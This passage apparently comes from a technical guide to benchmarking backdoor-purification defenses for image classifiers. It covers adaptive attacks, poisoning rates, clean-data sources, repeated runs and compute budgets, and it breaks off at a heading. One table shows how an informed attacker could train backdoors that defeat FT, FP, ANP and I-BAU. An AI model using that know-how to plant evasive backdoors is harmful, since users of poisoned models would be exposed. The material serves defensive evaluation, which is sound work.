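Every attack in a standard benchmark is older than the newest defenses. Developers can therefore adjust a new defense until it removes all of those attacks, and the published ASR will then be lower than a defender can expect against an attacker who adapts to it. Wu and colleagues describe the field as an arms race in which one side bases a new attack or defense on some observation and the other side soon finds a way to break it.

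*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives a more general reason. It argues that finding poisoned examples in a training set is not a well-defined problem without assumptions about the data or the attack. Every defense therefore relies on some assumption, stated or not. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's features, and others that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can design a backdoor that violates it.

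The argument carries over to purification, because a small clean set does not determine how the model should behave on triggered images. Each method fills this gap with an assumption, and these assumptions suggest where to attack:

| Method | What the method relies on | What an informed attacker could train for |
|---|---|---|
| FT | Training on clean images also disturbs the backdoor | A backdoor that survives simulated fine-tuning |
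| FP | Backdoor neurons respond weakly to clean images | Clean images that activate the same neurons |
| ANP | Backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights | Predictions that stay stable under such changes |
| I-BAU | Some small perturbation resembles the trigger | A trigger that no small perturbation resembles |

The FP row has a precedent in the sunglasses backdoor described earlier, which survived Fine-Pruning once clean images also activated its neurons. The other rows are starting points for testing, and some may reduce clean accuracy or ASR too much to be practical.

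For a downloaded checkpoint, the evaluator should assume a capable attacker. Whoever published the weights controlled the whole training process, so they could run the purification method themselves, check which backdoors survived and train again. An attacker who can only add altered images to someone else's dataset has fewer options. The evaluator should state which of these two attackers an adaptive test assumes.

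To run the test, the evaluator writes down the method's main assumption, adds a term to the attacker's training loss that works against that assumption, and trains a new backdoored model. If this model still has a high ASR and normal clean accuracy, the evaluator purifies it across the method's full range of purification strengths. Testing only the default setting is not enough, because the attack may only have changed which setting works best.

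A successful adaptive attack proves that the method has a weakness, but a failed one proves much less, since a better attacker might have succeeded and inventors have little incentive to try hard against their own method. Comparing methods by how well each one resists its own adaptive attack is therefore unfair, because it favors the method whose attacker tried least. It is better to run every method against every adaptive model in the comparison. An attack designed against ANP may also defeat FP, and the extra runs need no new backdoored models.

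These adaptive attacks happen before purification. An attacker may also be able to reactivate a backdoor afterwards, so a benchmark needs a separate test for reactivation.

### A minimal set of attacks

A reasonable minimum is one attack for each thing that the network can be made to learn:

| What the network learns | Attack | What the attack is good at exposing |
|---|---|---|
| A small pattern in one place | BadNets | Methods that fail at the basic task |
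| A faint pattern across the whole image | Blended | Methods that work only on concentrated backdoors |
| A particular distortion | WaNet | Methods that search for an added pattern |
| A match between trigger and image | Input-Aware | Methods that search for one shared trigger, and plain fine-tuning |
| An extra sign of the correct class | LC or SIG | Damage to the target class |
| Features that resemble clean ones | Adap-Blend | Methods that look for separate backdoor neurons or features |
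| Whatever violates the method's assumption | An adaptive attack for each method | Success that depends on an uninformed attacker |

BackdoorBench includes the attacks in the first six rows, although Adap-Blend may have to come from elsewhere. Where Narcissus works, it is a harder clean-label test than LC or SIG, but the evaluator has to confirm that it works. The set should also include Latent Backdoor if the team plans to attach a new classifier to the checkpoint.

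A benchmark should report the worst ASR over all attacks alongside the average, and name the attack that caused it. Suppose a method leaves an ASR of 2% on four similar patch attacks and 95% on Input-Aware. Its average is 20.6%, and adding more such patch attacks would lower that figure without making the method any safer. An attacker who knows which method the defender uses will choose Input-Aware.

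Averages are even more misleading when they leave out the attacks a defense failed to remove. In Song and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, FT has an average accuracy change of +0.70 points over the two attacks it removed. This looks better than ANP's +0.17 over all three attacks and is second only to FP's +1.16. A worst-case column would show that FT did not remove Input-Aware at all.

A method's worst-case result can only stay the same or get worse as an evaluator adds attacks, so a method tested against seven attacks will tend to look weaker than one tested against three. Two methods' worst cases are comparable only if both were tested on the same backdoored models.

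## Choosing the poisoning rates

After choosing the attacks, the evaluator has to decide how many training images each one poisons. For several purification methods, a backdoor planted with more images is easier to remove, so a higher poisoning rate does not always make a harder test, even though the network sees the trigger more often.

### Where ASR rises and where it falls

Wu and colleagues measured ASR on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 at rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. Without a defense, ASR rose with the rate in most cases. With a defense, the pattern depended on how the defense works:

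| Defenses | ASR as the poisoning rate increases |
|---|---|
| FT, FP, NAD, Neural Cleanse | Rises at first, then falls sharply |
| AC, SS, D-BR, D-ST, DBD and CLP | Keeps rising in most cases |
| ANP, I-BAU | Fairly low at all five rates, except against a few attacks |
| EP, BNP | Varies from attack to attack |

In the second row, every method except CLP filters the training data. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned images leaves 25 behind if there were 250, but 500 if there were 5,000. Those 500 images are about 1% of the training set, which is enough for many attacks. CLP prunes neurons instead. Wu and colleagues suggest that more neurons contribute to the backdoor at high poisoning rates, so CLP can't remove most of them without lowering clean accuracy.

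All four methods in the first row fine-tune the model on clean images. Their curves combine two effects, because ASR after purification equals ASR before purification multiplied by the share that survives. At low rates, more poison makes the attack stronger, so ASR after purification rises too. At high rates, the attack already works almost every time before purification and the surviving share drops, so ASR after purification falls.

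### Why heavy poisoning can help fine-tuning

To explain the drop, Wu and colleagues measured how strongly neurons responded to triggered images before and after FT under the clean-label attack LC. The responses changed much less at a 5% poisoning rate than at 10%.

They attribute the difference to how well the backdoored model already classified the clean images used for fine-tuning. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it classified 99% of them correctly, so the loss was low, fine-tuning hardly changed the weights and the backdoor survived. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, which meant about 200 errors among the 2,500 images instead of 25. Correcting these errors required larger changes to the weights, which also disrupted the backdoor.

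This is plausible for LC, but at 10%, a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 leaves the model no ordinary airplanes to learn from. About a tenth of the fine-tuning images are ordinary airplanes. If accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at 99%, an accuracy of about 29% on airplanes would bring the total down to 92%, so one missing class could account for the whole difference. A dirty-label attack at 10% doesn't have this effect, because it takes its images from many classes and leaves most of each class untouched.

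ABL, which isolates the training examples that the network learns fastest, shows a similar jump with LC. None of the 500 examples it isolated were poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, even though the training set contained 2,500 poisoned images, but all 500 were poisoned at 10%.

Results from Min and colleagues provide a test of the explanation on dirty-label attacks. They used ResNet-18 and kept the clean set out of the attacker's training data, so test accuracy should indicate how well a model handles those images before fine-tuning. As the poisoning rate rose from 5% to 10%, test accuracy fell from 94.09% to 93.11% for BadNets, from 94.91% to 94.36% for Blended, and from 94.54% to 94.34% for SSBA, whose nearly invisible trigger differs from image to image. Yet plain fine-tuning failed against all three attacks at 5% and worked at 10%. Such small changes in accuracy are unlikely to explain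 that reversal.

### Fine-tuning at low rates

Min and colleagues made an early systematic study of how fine-tuning fails at low poisoning rates. They tested plain fine-tuning and linear probing against BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC on CIFAR-10. They ran plain fine-tuning at three learning rates. Linear probing trains only the final classification layer and freezes the feature extractor. They focused on settings that kept clean accuracy at around 92%.

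Both methods worked at poisoning rates of 10% and above, and at 5% for LC. Linear probing brought ASR below 5% on every attack and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Both methods failed at lower rates. The same pattern appeared with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 and on GTSRB.

The results at a 1% poisoning rate show how complete the failure could be. Min and colleagues devised two variants, FE-tuning and FT-init, to change the features more. Both replace the final layer with a randomly initialized one. FE-tuning then freezes that layer and trains the rest of the network, while FT-init trains the whole network.

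| Attack at 1% | ASR before | Linear probing | Plain fine-tuning | FT-init | FE-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.83% | 16.72% | 3.18% |
| Blended | 98.12% | 98.98% | 82.36% | 61.23% | 8.50% |
| SSBA | 79.54% | 82.39% | 30.16% | 21.04% | 5.58% |
| LC | 99.16% | 99.98% | 94.83% | 89.86% | 64.97% |

They explain this using the features that the network computes just before its final layer, which they plotted in two dimensions for a Blended backdoor. At a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered images formed a separate group from clean images of the target class. A new final layer can treat the two groups differently, so linear probing is enough. At 1%, the triggered images were mixed in with the target class. The final layer then can't assign them to other classes without also misclassifying clean images of the target class, so the features themselves have to change.

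Two plots of one attack are weak evidence, and two-dimensional plots can distort distances. FE-tuning provides a better test because it forces the features to adapt to a random classifier. Across the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, it left an average ASR of 15.11%, compared with 74.36% for plain fine-tuning. It also lowered clean accuracy to 91.81%, from 94.68% before purification. These results fit the explanation, but they don't prove that mixed features caused the original failure, since retraining most of the network could disrupt a backdoor in other ways.

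FST was designed to move the features without losing as much accuracy. Across six attacks and an adaptive one, at poisoning rates between 0.3% and 5%, it left an average ASR of 0.52% on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 93.07%. The adaptive attack, Adap-Blend, combines a very low poisoning rate with additional triggered images that keep their correct labels, so that triggered and clean images produce similar features. It poisoned only 150 images and had an ASR of 83.03%, which FST lowered to 1.37%. At rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the ASR after FST never exceeded 3.33%. These results come from the paper that introduced FST. On VGG19-BN, FST left a higher average ASR of 6.18%.

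Later evidence on the low-rate claim is mixed and comes from studies with other aims. The BackdoorBench curves support it, since ASR after fine-tuning falls sharply at high rates with a different architecture and a larger clean set. But Wei and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning failed against Blended at 10%, while Min and colleagues found that it worked at that rate. LC became removable at 5% in one study and only at 10% in the other. The rate at which fine-tuning starts to work evidently depends on the learning rate, the clean set and the details of the attack, so a benchmark can't treat 10% as a safe threshold.

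The pattern also does not hold on a larger pretrained model. Min and colleagues planted backdoors in a Swin transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, by fine-tuning it on poisoned Tiny ImageNet images. They tested I-BAU, a simplified FT-SAM called FT+SAM, and NGF, which fine-tunes with updates rescaled to the curvature of the loss. Averaged over BadNets, Blended and SSBA, all three left a lower ASR at a 0.5% poisoning rate than at 5%. For NGF, the ASR was 37.5% at the lower rate and 54.6% at the higher one. The attacks were slightly weaker at the lower rate, with an average ASR of 90.7% before purification instead of 99.7%, but that explains only part of the difference.

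### How the rate reorders the methods

The CIFAR-10 results of Min and colleagues also show how the poisoning rate affects a ranking. Averaging ASR over BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SSBA, SIG and LC gives:

| Method | 5% poisoning | 1% poisoning | 0.5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 98.8% | 89.9% | 75.5% |
| FST | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 2.4% | 1.8% | 20.2% |
| NGF | 13.0% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
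| I-BAU | 30.1% | 10.2% | 24.7% |
| FT+SAM | 11.5% | 14.5% | 36.9% |

FT+SAM is third at 5% and last at the two lower rates. ANP drops from second to third at 0.5% only because LC kept an ASR of 98.17% against it. Without LC, ANP's average ASR at that rate would be 4.6% and NGF's 8.1%. ANP also had an advantage because Min and colleagues chose its pruning threshold partly by true ASR.

I-BAU does best at the middle rate, which doesn't fit either explanation of fine-tuning. Much of this comes from SIG, whose ASR after I-BAU was 84.97% at 5%, 18.33% at 1% and 37.80% at 0.5%. The pattern could be due to chance, and checking that would require repeated runs.

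Anyone who quotes the paper's summary figures should also recalculate I-BAU's average ASR on CIFAR-10. The paper gives 54.46%, but the individual results average about 21%. This correction reduces FST's reported advantage over I-BAU, averaged over CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, from 32.16 points of ASR to about 16.

Abad and colleagues tested a wider range of defenses on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over attacks and four architectures. These are the eight defenses with the lowest ASR at both ends of their range:

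| Defense | ASR at 0.5% | ASR at 20% | Clean accuracy at 0.5% | Clean accuracy at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 0.0% | 23.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 68.3% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 26.2% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 17.5% | 55.2% | 48.4% |
| CBD | 30.4% | 37.8% | 48.0% | 40.6% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 25.0% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 20.7% | 64.6% | 60.5% |
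| Reback | 38.4% | 13.3% | 38.8% | 31.2% |

Metasift falls from second place to eighth, and Reback rises from eighth to first. This ranking leaves out ABL, but including it could move any other defense by at most one place. Spectral Signatures, Scale-Up, compatibility clustering and BadExpert fill the bottom four places at both rates.

Over all twelve defenses, Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 1/3, which suggests some agreement, but most of it comes from the same four defenses ranking last in both. For the eight in the table, τ is −0.43, so a defense that does well at 0.5% tends to do worse than the others at 20%.

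Only AIBD, I-BAU and NAD work on a finished model, so the team with the downloaded checkpoint can ignore the rest. AIBD makes the classifier unusable by reducing its clean accuracy to about 3%, which leaves I-BAU and NAD. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, I-BAU's ASR is 7.4 points lower than NAD's, but its clean accuracy is also 25.7 points lower, so the choice depends on how much accuracy the team can give up. At 20%, NAD is better on both measurements. Ranking the two by ASR alone would show a narrow reversal between the rates and omit NAD's lead of over 20 points in clean accuracy at both.

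### Checking whether the rate caused the change

The columns of this comparison differ in the attacks they include as well as in the poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues ran Narcissus at only three rates, one of which was 0%, because clean-label attacks can't poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100. Narcissus, which is hard to remove, therefore counts toward the averages at 0.5% but not at 20%.

This could explain NAD's entire improvement. Suppose each attack counts equally in the average and NAD left Narcissus with an ASR of 60% at the 0.5% poisoning rate. The other four attacks would then average (5 × 32.0 − 60) / 4 = 25.0%, the same as NAD's ASR at the 20% poisoning rate. An ASR of 60% is quite possible, since Narcissus averaged about 69% on CIFAR-100 without a defense.

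Metasift's decline is too large for this explanation. Even if Metasift had removed Narcissus completely, the other four attacks would average at most 10.4% at the 0.5% rate, far below 68.3%.

Abad and colleagues also don't report ASR without a defense at each rate, only its average over rates. ASR under BadExpert is a rough substitute because BadExpert mostly leaves backdoors active. It was 66.8% at a 0.5% poisoning rate and 98.7% at 20%. If those figures are close to the undefended values, I-BAU leaves about 37% of the undefended ASR at the lower rate and 27% at the higher one, although the ASR itself rises slightly. NAD leaves about 48% at the lower rate and 25% at the higher one.

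Abad and colleagues argue that the low poisoning rates common in published papers favour defenses. That is true of methods that filter data, whose ASR rises with the rate. But the experiments on small classifiers suggest that fine-tuning works better at higher rates, so a paper that tests only high rates can make a weak fine-tuning method look good.

Their 0% rate is also useful. On ImageNet-1K, NAD had an ASR of 50.0% at 5% and 20%, but also at 0%, where there was no backdoor, so the figure isn't evidence that a backdoor partly survived. Clean accuracy was 0.1% throughout, which is what a classifier would get on 1,000 classes if it gave every image the same label. The ASR probably means that this label happened to be the target class in half the runs.

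### Rates and numbers of images

The same rate corresponds to very different numbers of poisoned images:

| Dataset | Training images | Poisoned at 0.1% | Poisoned at 1% | Highest rate for a clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 500 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 50 | 500 | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | about 1.28 million | about 1,280 | about 12,800 | about 0.1% |

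An attacker who has to get altered images into someone else's dataset probably cares most about how many images that takes. Fifty may be easy to place and 1,280 much harder, even though both are 0.1% of their respective datasets.

The poisoning rate determines how often a poisoned image appears during training, while the count determines how many different examples of the trigger the network sees. At a rate of 0.1% and 128 images per batch, about one batch in eight contains a poisoned image, whatever the size of the dataset. Wu and colleagues found that each poisoned image changes the weights strongly, and in a more consistent direction than clean images do, but that at 0.1% there were too few poisoned images to dominate training. This suggests that the rate matters, but on a single dataset the rate and the count always change together. Experiments on language-model pretraining suggest that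 the count can matter more.

The number of classes also matters. If a dirty-label attacker poisons a share p of a balanced dataset with C classes, using only images from outside the target class, the share of target-labelled images that carry the trigger is

p / (p + 1/C).

At a poisoning rate of 1%, triggered images make up 9% of the training images labelled as the target class on CIFAR-10, 50% on CIFAR-100 and 91% on ImageNet-1K, where there are ten triggered images for every genuine one. This share could well affect how the network separates triggered images from the target class, so a result at 1% on CIFAR-10 may not predict the result at 1% on a dataset with more classes.

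To separate rate from count, an evaluator can train three models, one on the full CIFAR-10 training set with 250 poisoned images (0.5%), one on a random half of it with 250 (1%), and one on the full set with 500 (1%). The first two models have the same number of poisoned images, and the last two have the same poisoning rate. The model trained on half the data will have lower clean accuracy, so the evaluator also needs to train a model on the same half without poisoning for comparison.

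### Which rates to run

According to Abad and colleagues, papers most often use poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. About 5% of defense papers use 0.5%, and about 10% use 20%. Testing only at 1% and 5% can miss failures at lower rates, as well as the sharp improvement that some fine-tuning methods show by 10%.

For dirty-label attacks, a reasonable set is 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, with 0.1% added for attacks that still work at that rate. If computing time allows only two nonzero rates, 0.5% and 10% are the most informative pair. BackdoorBench provides ready-made models, so testing another rate often requires only the purification runs.

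For clean-label attacks, the evaluator should also state the rate as a share of the target class. Poisoning 10% or 50% of the class means poisoning 1% or 5% of the training set on CIFAR-10, but only 0.1% or 0.5% on CIFAR-100. Poisoning the whole class is worth testing separately.

Benchmarks should report the undefended ASR at the same poisoning rate beside every result. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Min and colleagues, the ASR of WaNet before purification was 96.18% at a 5% poisoning rate, 70.13% at 1% and only 16.56% at 0.5%. After purification at 0.5%, none of the methods had an ASR above 1.3%, but this is weak evidence that any of them works because the ASR was already low. A low starting ASR also lowers the maximum possible value of combined scores such as DER.

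Readers also need the starting ASR to see when purification has made a backdoor stronger. On GTSRB, a SIG backdoor with a 0.4% poisoning rate had an ASR of 63.87%, and FT-init raised it to 93.14%. A reader who saw only the second figure would assume that FT-init had slightly weakened a strong backdoor.

Evaluators should set a minimum starting ASR in advance and mark weaker attacks as failed. Min and colleagues left out attacks below 25% on CIFAR-100 and below 20% on Tiny ImageNet, but kept WaNet at 16.56% on CIFAR-10. Averages compared across poisoning rates should include only attacks that met the minimum at every rate. Otherwise the mix of attacks changes from one rate to the next, as it did with Narcissus.

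The choice of which images to poison also matters more at low rates. Wu and colleagues compared four selection methods and found clear differences in ASR at 1%, but similar results for most of the methods at 10%. Extra backdoored models are therefore most useful at the low end of the range.

A defender does not know the poisoning rate, so each method's settings should be the same at every rate or chosen by a rule that does not use ASR. The comparison should report each method's worst result across rates as well as its average, because an attacker can pick the rate at which the backdoor best survives purification. Against LC on CIFAR-10, ANP left an ASR of 4.77% at a rate of 5% and 4.18% at 1%, but 98.17% at 0.5%. Testing only the two most common rates would have led to the conclusion that ANP removes this attack.

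## Setting the defender's clean data, repetitions and compute

The evaluator has to decide what data the defender may use to purify the backdoored models. Many protocols provide 5% of the original training set, as Song and colleagues do in their main experiments and BackdoorBench does for fine-tuning methods. But someone who downloads a checkpoint rarely has any of its training data.

Abad and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for models that people share through public repositories. They suggest giving the defender images that resemble the training data but were not part of it, though even this may be more than a real defender would have. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) considers attackers who distribute a finished model, but still gives the defender a small dataset from the same distribution as the training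 data.

### How many clean images

A clean set of 5% of the training data averages 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. Song and colleagues draw their clean sets without balancing the classes, so by chance some CIFAR-100 classes will have only about 15 images. This could contribute to the large losses they found in individual classes. A benchmark should state the number of images per class as well as the percentage.

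Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, tested 16 purification methods with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. They used eight attacks, three datasets and four architectures, and drew ten different clean sets for each size. They ran 122,236 experiments in total.

Having fewer images reduced the performance of fine-tuning methods most. FT-SAM, NAD and PBE (which also trains on slightly perturbed images) lost considerably more clean accuracy. The loss was smaller for SAU, which looks for perturbations that push the original and updated models towards the same wrong class, then trains the model to resist them. The pruning methods ANP and BNP largely kept their accuracy, although ANP left a higher ASR with fewer images. Dunnett and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, since fine-tuning can change every weight to suit a handful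 of images.

A comparison that uses 250 clean images per class makes fine-tuning look better relative to pruning than it would for a defender with only ten per class, especially once that defender has set some of the ten aside for testing.

### Where the clean images come from

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested how the source of the clean set affects purification. Three of the four authors also developed D3. They kept the size at 5% of the training set and compared five sources:

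- training images that the model had already seen, chosen with perfect knowledge of which ones were poisoned
- images from the same dataset that they had reserved before training
- images with brightness changes that the model had not met in training
- synthetic images from generative models
- for CIFAR-10 only, external images taken from ImageNet and reduced in size

They tested seven purification methods against seven attacks at a 10% poisoning rate, and repeated each experiment in their main comparison of data sources five times. Seen images preserved the most clean accuracy with every method. Each cell in the table below gives clean accuracy, then ASR, for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. NPD inserts a small trainable layer that suppresses features linked to the trigger.

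| Method | Reserved | Brightness-shifted | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | 90.20% / 1.22% | 89.72% / 1.58% | 87.82% / 0.83% | 79.66% / 0.80% |
| ANP | 89.03% / 1.28% | 86.91% / 0.28% | 88.44% / 0.46% | 82.74% / 0.00% |
| FT | 88.72% / 1.90% | 88.23% / 1.57% | 86.19% / 3.23% | 76.42% / 1.67% |
| NPD | 87.85% / 0.20% | 87.58% / 0.38% | 87.30% / 1.00% | 84.33% / 0.11% |
| SAU | 86.79% / 0.68% | 87.58% / 1.73% | 88.50% / 0.42% | 79.87% / 0.78% |
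| FST | 86.53% / 0.23% | 86.31% / 0.53% | 85.04% / 0.29% | 77.55% / 0.29% |

Every method removed the backdoor with every source, so the ranking depends on clean accuracy. FT lost 12.3 more points of accuracy with external images than with reserved ones, while NPD lost only 3.5 more. FT-SAM fell from first place to fourth, and NPD rose from fourth to first. Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 1/15, so a ranking based on reserved images is almost no help in choosing a method for a defender with external images.

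Clean accuracy can fall far more on harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM with synthetic images lowered the ASR of BadNets to 0.04% but also lowered clean accuracy to 15.39%.

However, plain fine-tuning struggled against Blended when it used seen images and did better with unseen ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that unseen images push the weights further from their backdoored starting point. When seen images already worked well against an attack, unseen images sometimes made ASR more variable.

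This could help explain why fine-tuning removed Blended at a 10% poisoning rate in Min and colleagues' experiments but not in the D3 paper. Min and colleagues used unseen images, whereas Wei and colleagues list the D3 paper among those that used seen ones. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so only a direct test could show whether the choice of images contributed.

A defender can sometimes compensate for a poor source of clean data. Wei and colleagues' Guided Input Calibration slightly alters each clean image so that the suspect model classifies it correctly with more confidence. With external images, it raised FT's accuracy from 76.42% to 85.06%. FST's accuracy rose by 6.8 points, but its ASR also rose, from 0.29% to 1.02%. The method uses the backdoored model to guide the changes, so it could in principle make target-class images resemble the trigger. Wei and colleagues limit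 the size of the changes and report that the altered images do not look like poisoned ones.

All the methods in the table assume labels from the checkpoint's own classes. The team in the running example has labels for its own task, which may have different classes. BCU avoids this problem by training a partly reinitialised copy to reproduce the original model's output probabilities. This can be done with unlabelled images from another source. Dunnett and colleagues left BCU out because a fair test would have required several extra datasets and too much computing time.

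To test the effect of the clean data's source, an evaluator should change only the clean set and keep the backdoored model fixed. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) does this with three levels of mismatch between the defender's data and the attacker's.

### Why one run is not enough

Abad and colleagues ran the same experiment ten times for each defense, using BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A defender who saw stable clean accuracy across runs could easily mistake an unreliable defense for a reliable one.

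At least three things can vary between runs:

- **The backdoored model.** A new training run changes the initial weights and the choice of poisoned images.
- **The clean set.** Another random draw gives the defender different images.
- **The purification seed.** This controls the order of the images and any random initial weights, such as FST's new classifier.

Song and colleagues varied the clean set and the purification seed but not the backdoored model. The comparison is fairer because, within each repetition, every method started from the same weights and received the same clean set. However, the results cannot show whether the ranking would hold for another model backdoored with the same attack.

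Extra purification runs do not fix this. Suppose an evaluator trains m backdoored models and purifies each one r times. If σ_m is the standard deviation of ASR between models and σ_r is the standard deviation between purification runs on the same model, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_m²/m + σ_r²/(mr)).

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between models (σ_m) and 5 points between runs on the same model (σ_r). Nine runs on one model then give a standard error of 10.1 points, while nine runs split evenly across three models give 6.0. The evaluator should therefore train at least three backdoored models per attack and use a new clean set and seed for each purification run. Repeating a few runs with the same clean set but different seeds would separate the effect of the seed from that of the clean set.

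Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean with its standard deviation, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results) and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). These can all mislead when purification either works or fails completely. If ASR is 2% in nine runs and 98% in the tenth, the mean is 11.6% with a standard deviation of 30.4 points, which describes none of the runs. The interquartile range is zero, so it hides the failure. The coefficient of variation can also be very large when ASR is harmlessly close to zero.

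It is better to plot every run and state how many exceeded a limit set in advance, such as an ASR of 10%. Even if ten out of ten runs stay within the limit, the method may still be unreliable, because one that fails in 26% of independent runs has about a 5% chance of producing that result.

When all methods share the same models and clean sets, the evaluator should also report the difference between two methods within each matched run. This removes variation that affects both methods equally and can reveal a consistent advantage that is hard to see in the separate averages.

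### Testing a checkpoint without a backdoor

A defender usually does not know whether a checkpoint has a backdoor. If only one suspect checkpoint in a hundred has one, 99 of every 100 purifications can only alter a clean model. Yet Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss how their defense affects clean models.

Their own experiments on CIFAR-100 include a poisoning rate of zero. Without an attack or a defense, clean accuracy was 79.09% for DenseNet-121, 76.87% for ResNet-18, 72.44% for VGG-19 and 91.09% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, an average of 79.9%.

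| Defense | Clean accuracy with no backdoor | Difference from 79.9% |
|---|---|---|
| NAD | 68.3% | −11.6 points |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | −40.3 points |
| AIBD | 3.6% | −76.3 points |

With the same default settings, accuracy was only slightly lower at a poisoning rate of 0.5% than with no poisoning, so most of the accuracy loss occurs whether or not there is a backdoor to remove.

Some methods do much less harm. *Plato's Form* (2026) introduces ProtoPurify, a purifier for language models, and tests it on two models without backdoors. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.4% on Emotion, a text emotion-recognition dataset, and from 92.8% to 90.2% on SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews. A loss of about two points may be acceptable when there is good reason to suspect a model, but a service that purifies every model it receives would also lower the accuracy of the clean ones.

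Every comparison should include at least one checkpoint without a backdoor, purified with the same clean sets and settings as the others. The evaluator should report this checkpoint's worst-class preservation loss and overall accuracy as a baseline for the losses on backdoored models.

### Run time and missing results

Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, an average of almost an hour and a half each. That total excludes runs that timed out and all runs of two methods, Unicorn and Neural Cleanse. All the study's computing, including preparation and errors, used a full year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

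Compatibility clustering, AIBD and PDB did not finish within ten hours in some settings. Some ImageNet-1K runs timed out after 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. Only about 5% of the surveyed papers report run time. Benchmarks should measure run time on both backdoored and clean models, because a backdoor slows some defenses and speeds up others.

Runs that fail or time out are usually the difficult ones, so leaving them out makes a method look better. Suppose a method reduces ASR to 5% on each of three models and times out on a fourth, whose backdoor works on 98% of triggered images. The average over completed runs is 5%. But the fourth model still has its original backdoor, and counting its 98% ASR raises the average to 28%.

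Missing runs can also distort clean accuracy. BadExpert screens inputs for triggers and should not make a clean model more accurate, but its average in the zero-poison column is 82.4%, above the undefended 79.9%. The undefended average without VGG-19 is also 82.4%, so BadExpert's VGG-19 runs may be missing. The losses in the table above are uncertain for the same reason. If one architecture were missing from NAD's average, the correct baseline could be anywhere from 76.1% to 82.4%.

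Dunnett and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10, because the compute it needs grows with the number of classes. Its overall results are therefore comparable only with other methods' CIFAR-10 results. Song and colleagues' averages have a similar bias because they include only qualifying runs.

An evaluator should state the time limit, the hardware and the number of attempted and completed runs for each method. Two averages are useful, one over only the conditions that every method completed and one that counts each unfinished run as an unpurified model. The first can favour methods that fail on hard cases, while the second shows what a defender with the same time limit would get.

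### A test grid for a small team

A small team can save most of the computing time by screening several methods first and repeating only the experiments that could change its choice. FT, Fine-Pruning, FT-SAM and SAU are reasonable candidates. In the median results of Dunnett and colleagues, no pruning method improved on Fine-Pruning. Their medians also show that, among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU removed backdoors clearly better than FT, with some loss of clean accuracy.

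The attacks can be BadNets, Blended, Input-Aware and one clean-label attack, either LC or SIG, each at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 10%. On datasets with more than ten classes, the upper rate for the clean-label attack has to be below 10%. Two rates are probably enough for screening. Dunnett and colleagues found that rates between 1% and 10% mattered less than the attack, the dataset or the number of clean images, although FT-SAM's ASR did depend on the rate.

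| Stage | What the team runs | New models | Purification runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 4 methods on 8 backdoored models and 1 clean model | 9 | 36 |
| Repetition | The 2 best methods on the 3 hardest attack settings and the clean setting, with 3 new models each and 3 clean sets per model | 12 | 72 |
| Clean data | The same 2 methods on 1 model from each of the 4 settings, with 2 other clean sets | 0 | 16 |
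| Total | | 21 | 124 |

For the first two stages, the clean sets should match the team's own images in number and source. The third stage uses two clean sets. One is a quarter the size of the earlier sets, and the other contains reserved images from the original dataset, which make the results easier to compare with published ones.

At Abad and colleagues' average run time, the 124 purification runs would take about seven and a half days, plus the time to train the models. Running all four methods on all nine settings, with three models, three clean sets per model and three sources of clean data, would take 972 runs and about 59 days. These times could be much shorter on small images, since the average includes ImageNet-1K.

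The team should base its final figures only on the second stage. A method may have reached that stage partly because of lucky screening results, and including them would make it look better than it is. If computing time remains, training more backdoored models for the hardest settings will usually be more informative than purifying the existing ones again.

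## Checking whether the backdoor is gone or only suppressed

All the ASR figures so far come from testing purified models on the original trigger with their weights fixed. When ASR is low, purification may have removed the part of the network that detects the trigger, or the network may still detect it but the later layers no longer map that signal to the target class. The second explanation is plausible for FST, which replaces the final layer.

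The difference may matter little for a classifier that nobody will train again. But the team with the downloaded checkpoint plans to fine-tune it on their own photographs, which will change the purified weights. If the network still detects the trigger, a small change to those weights could reconnect the trigger to an output.

### How quickly purified models relearn the trigger

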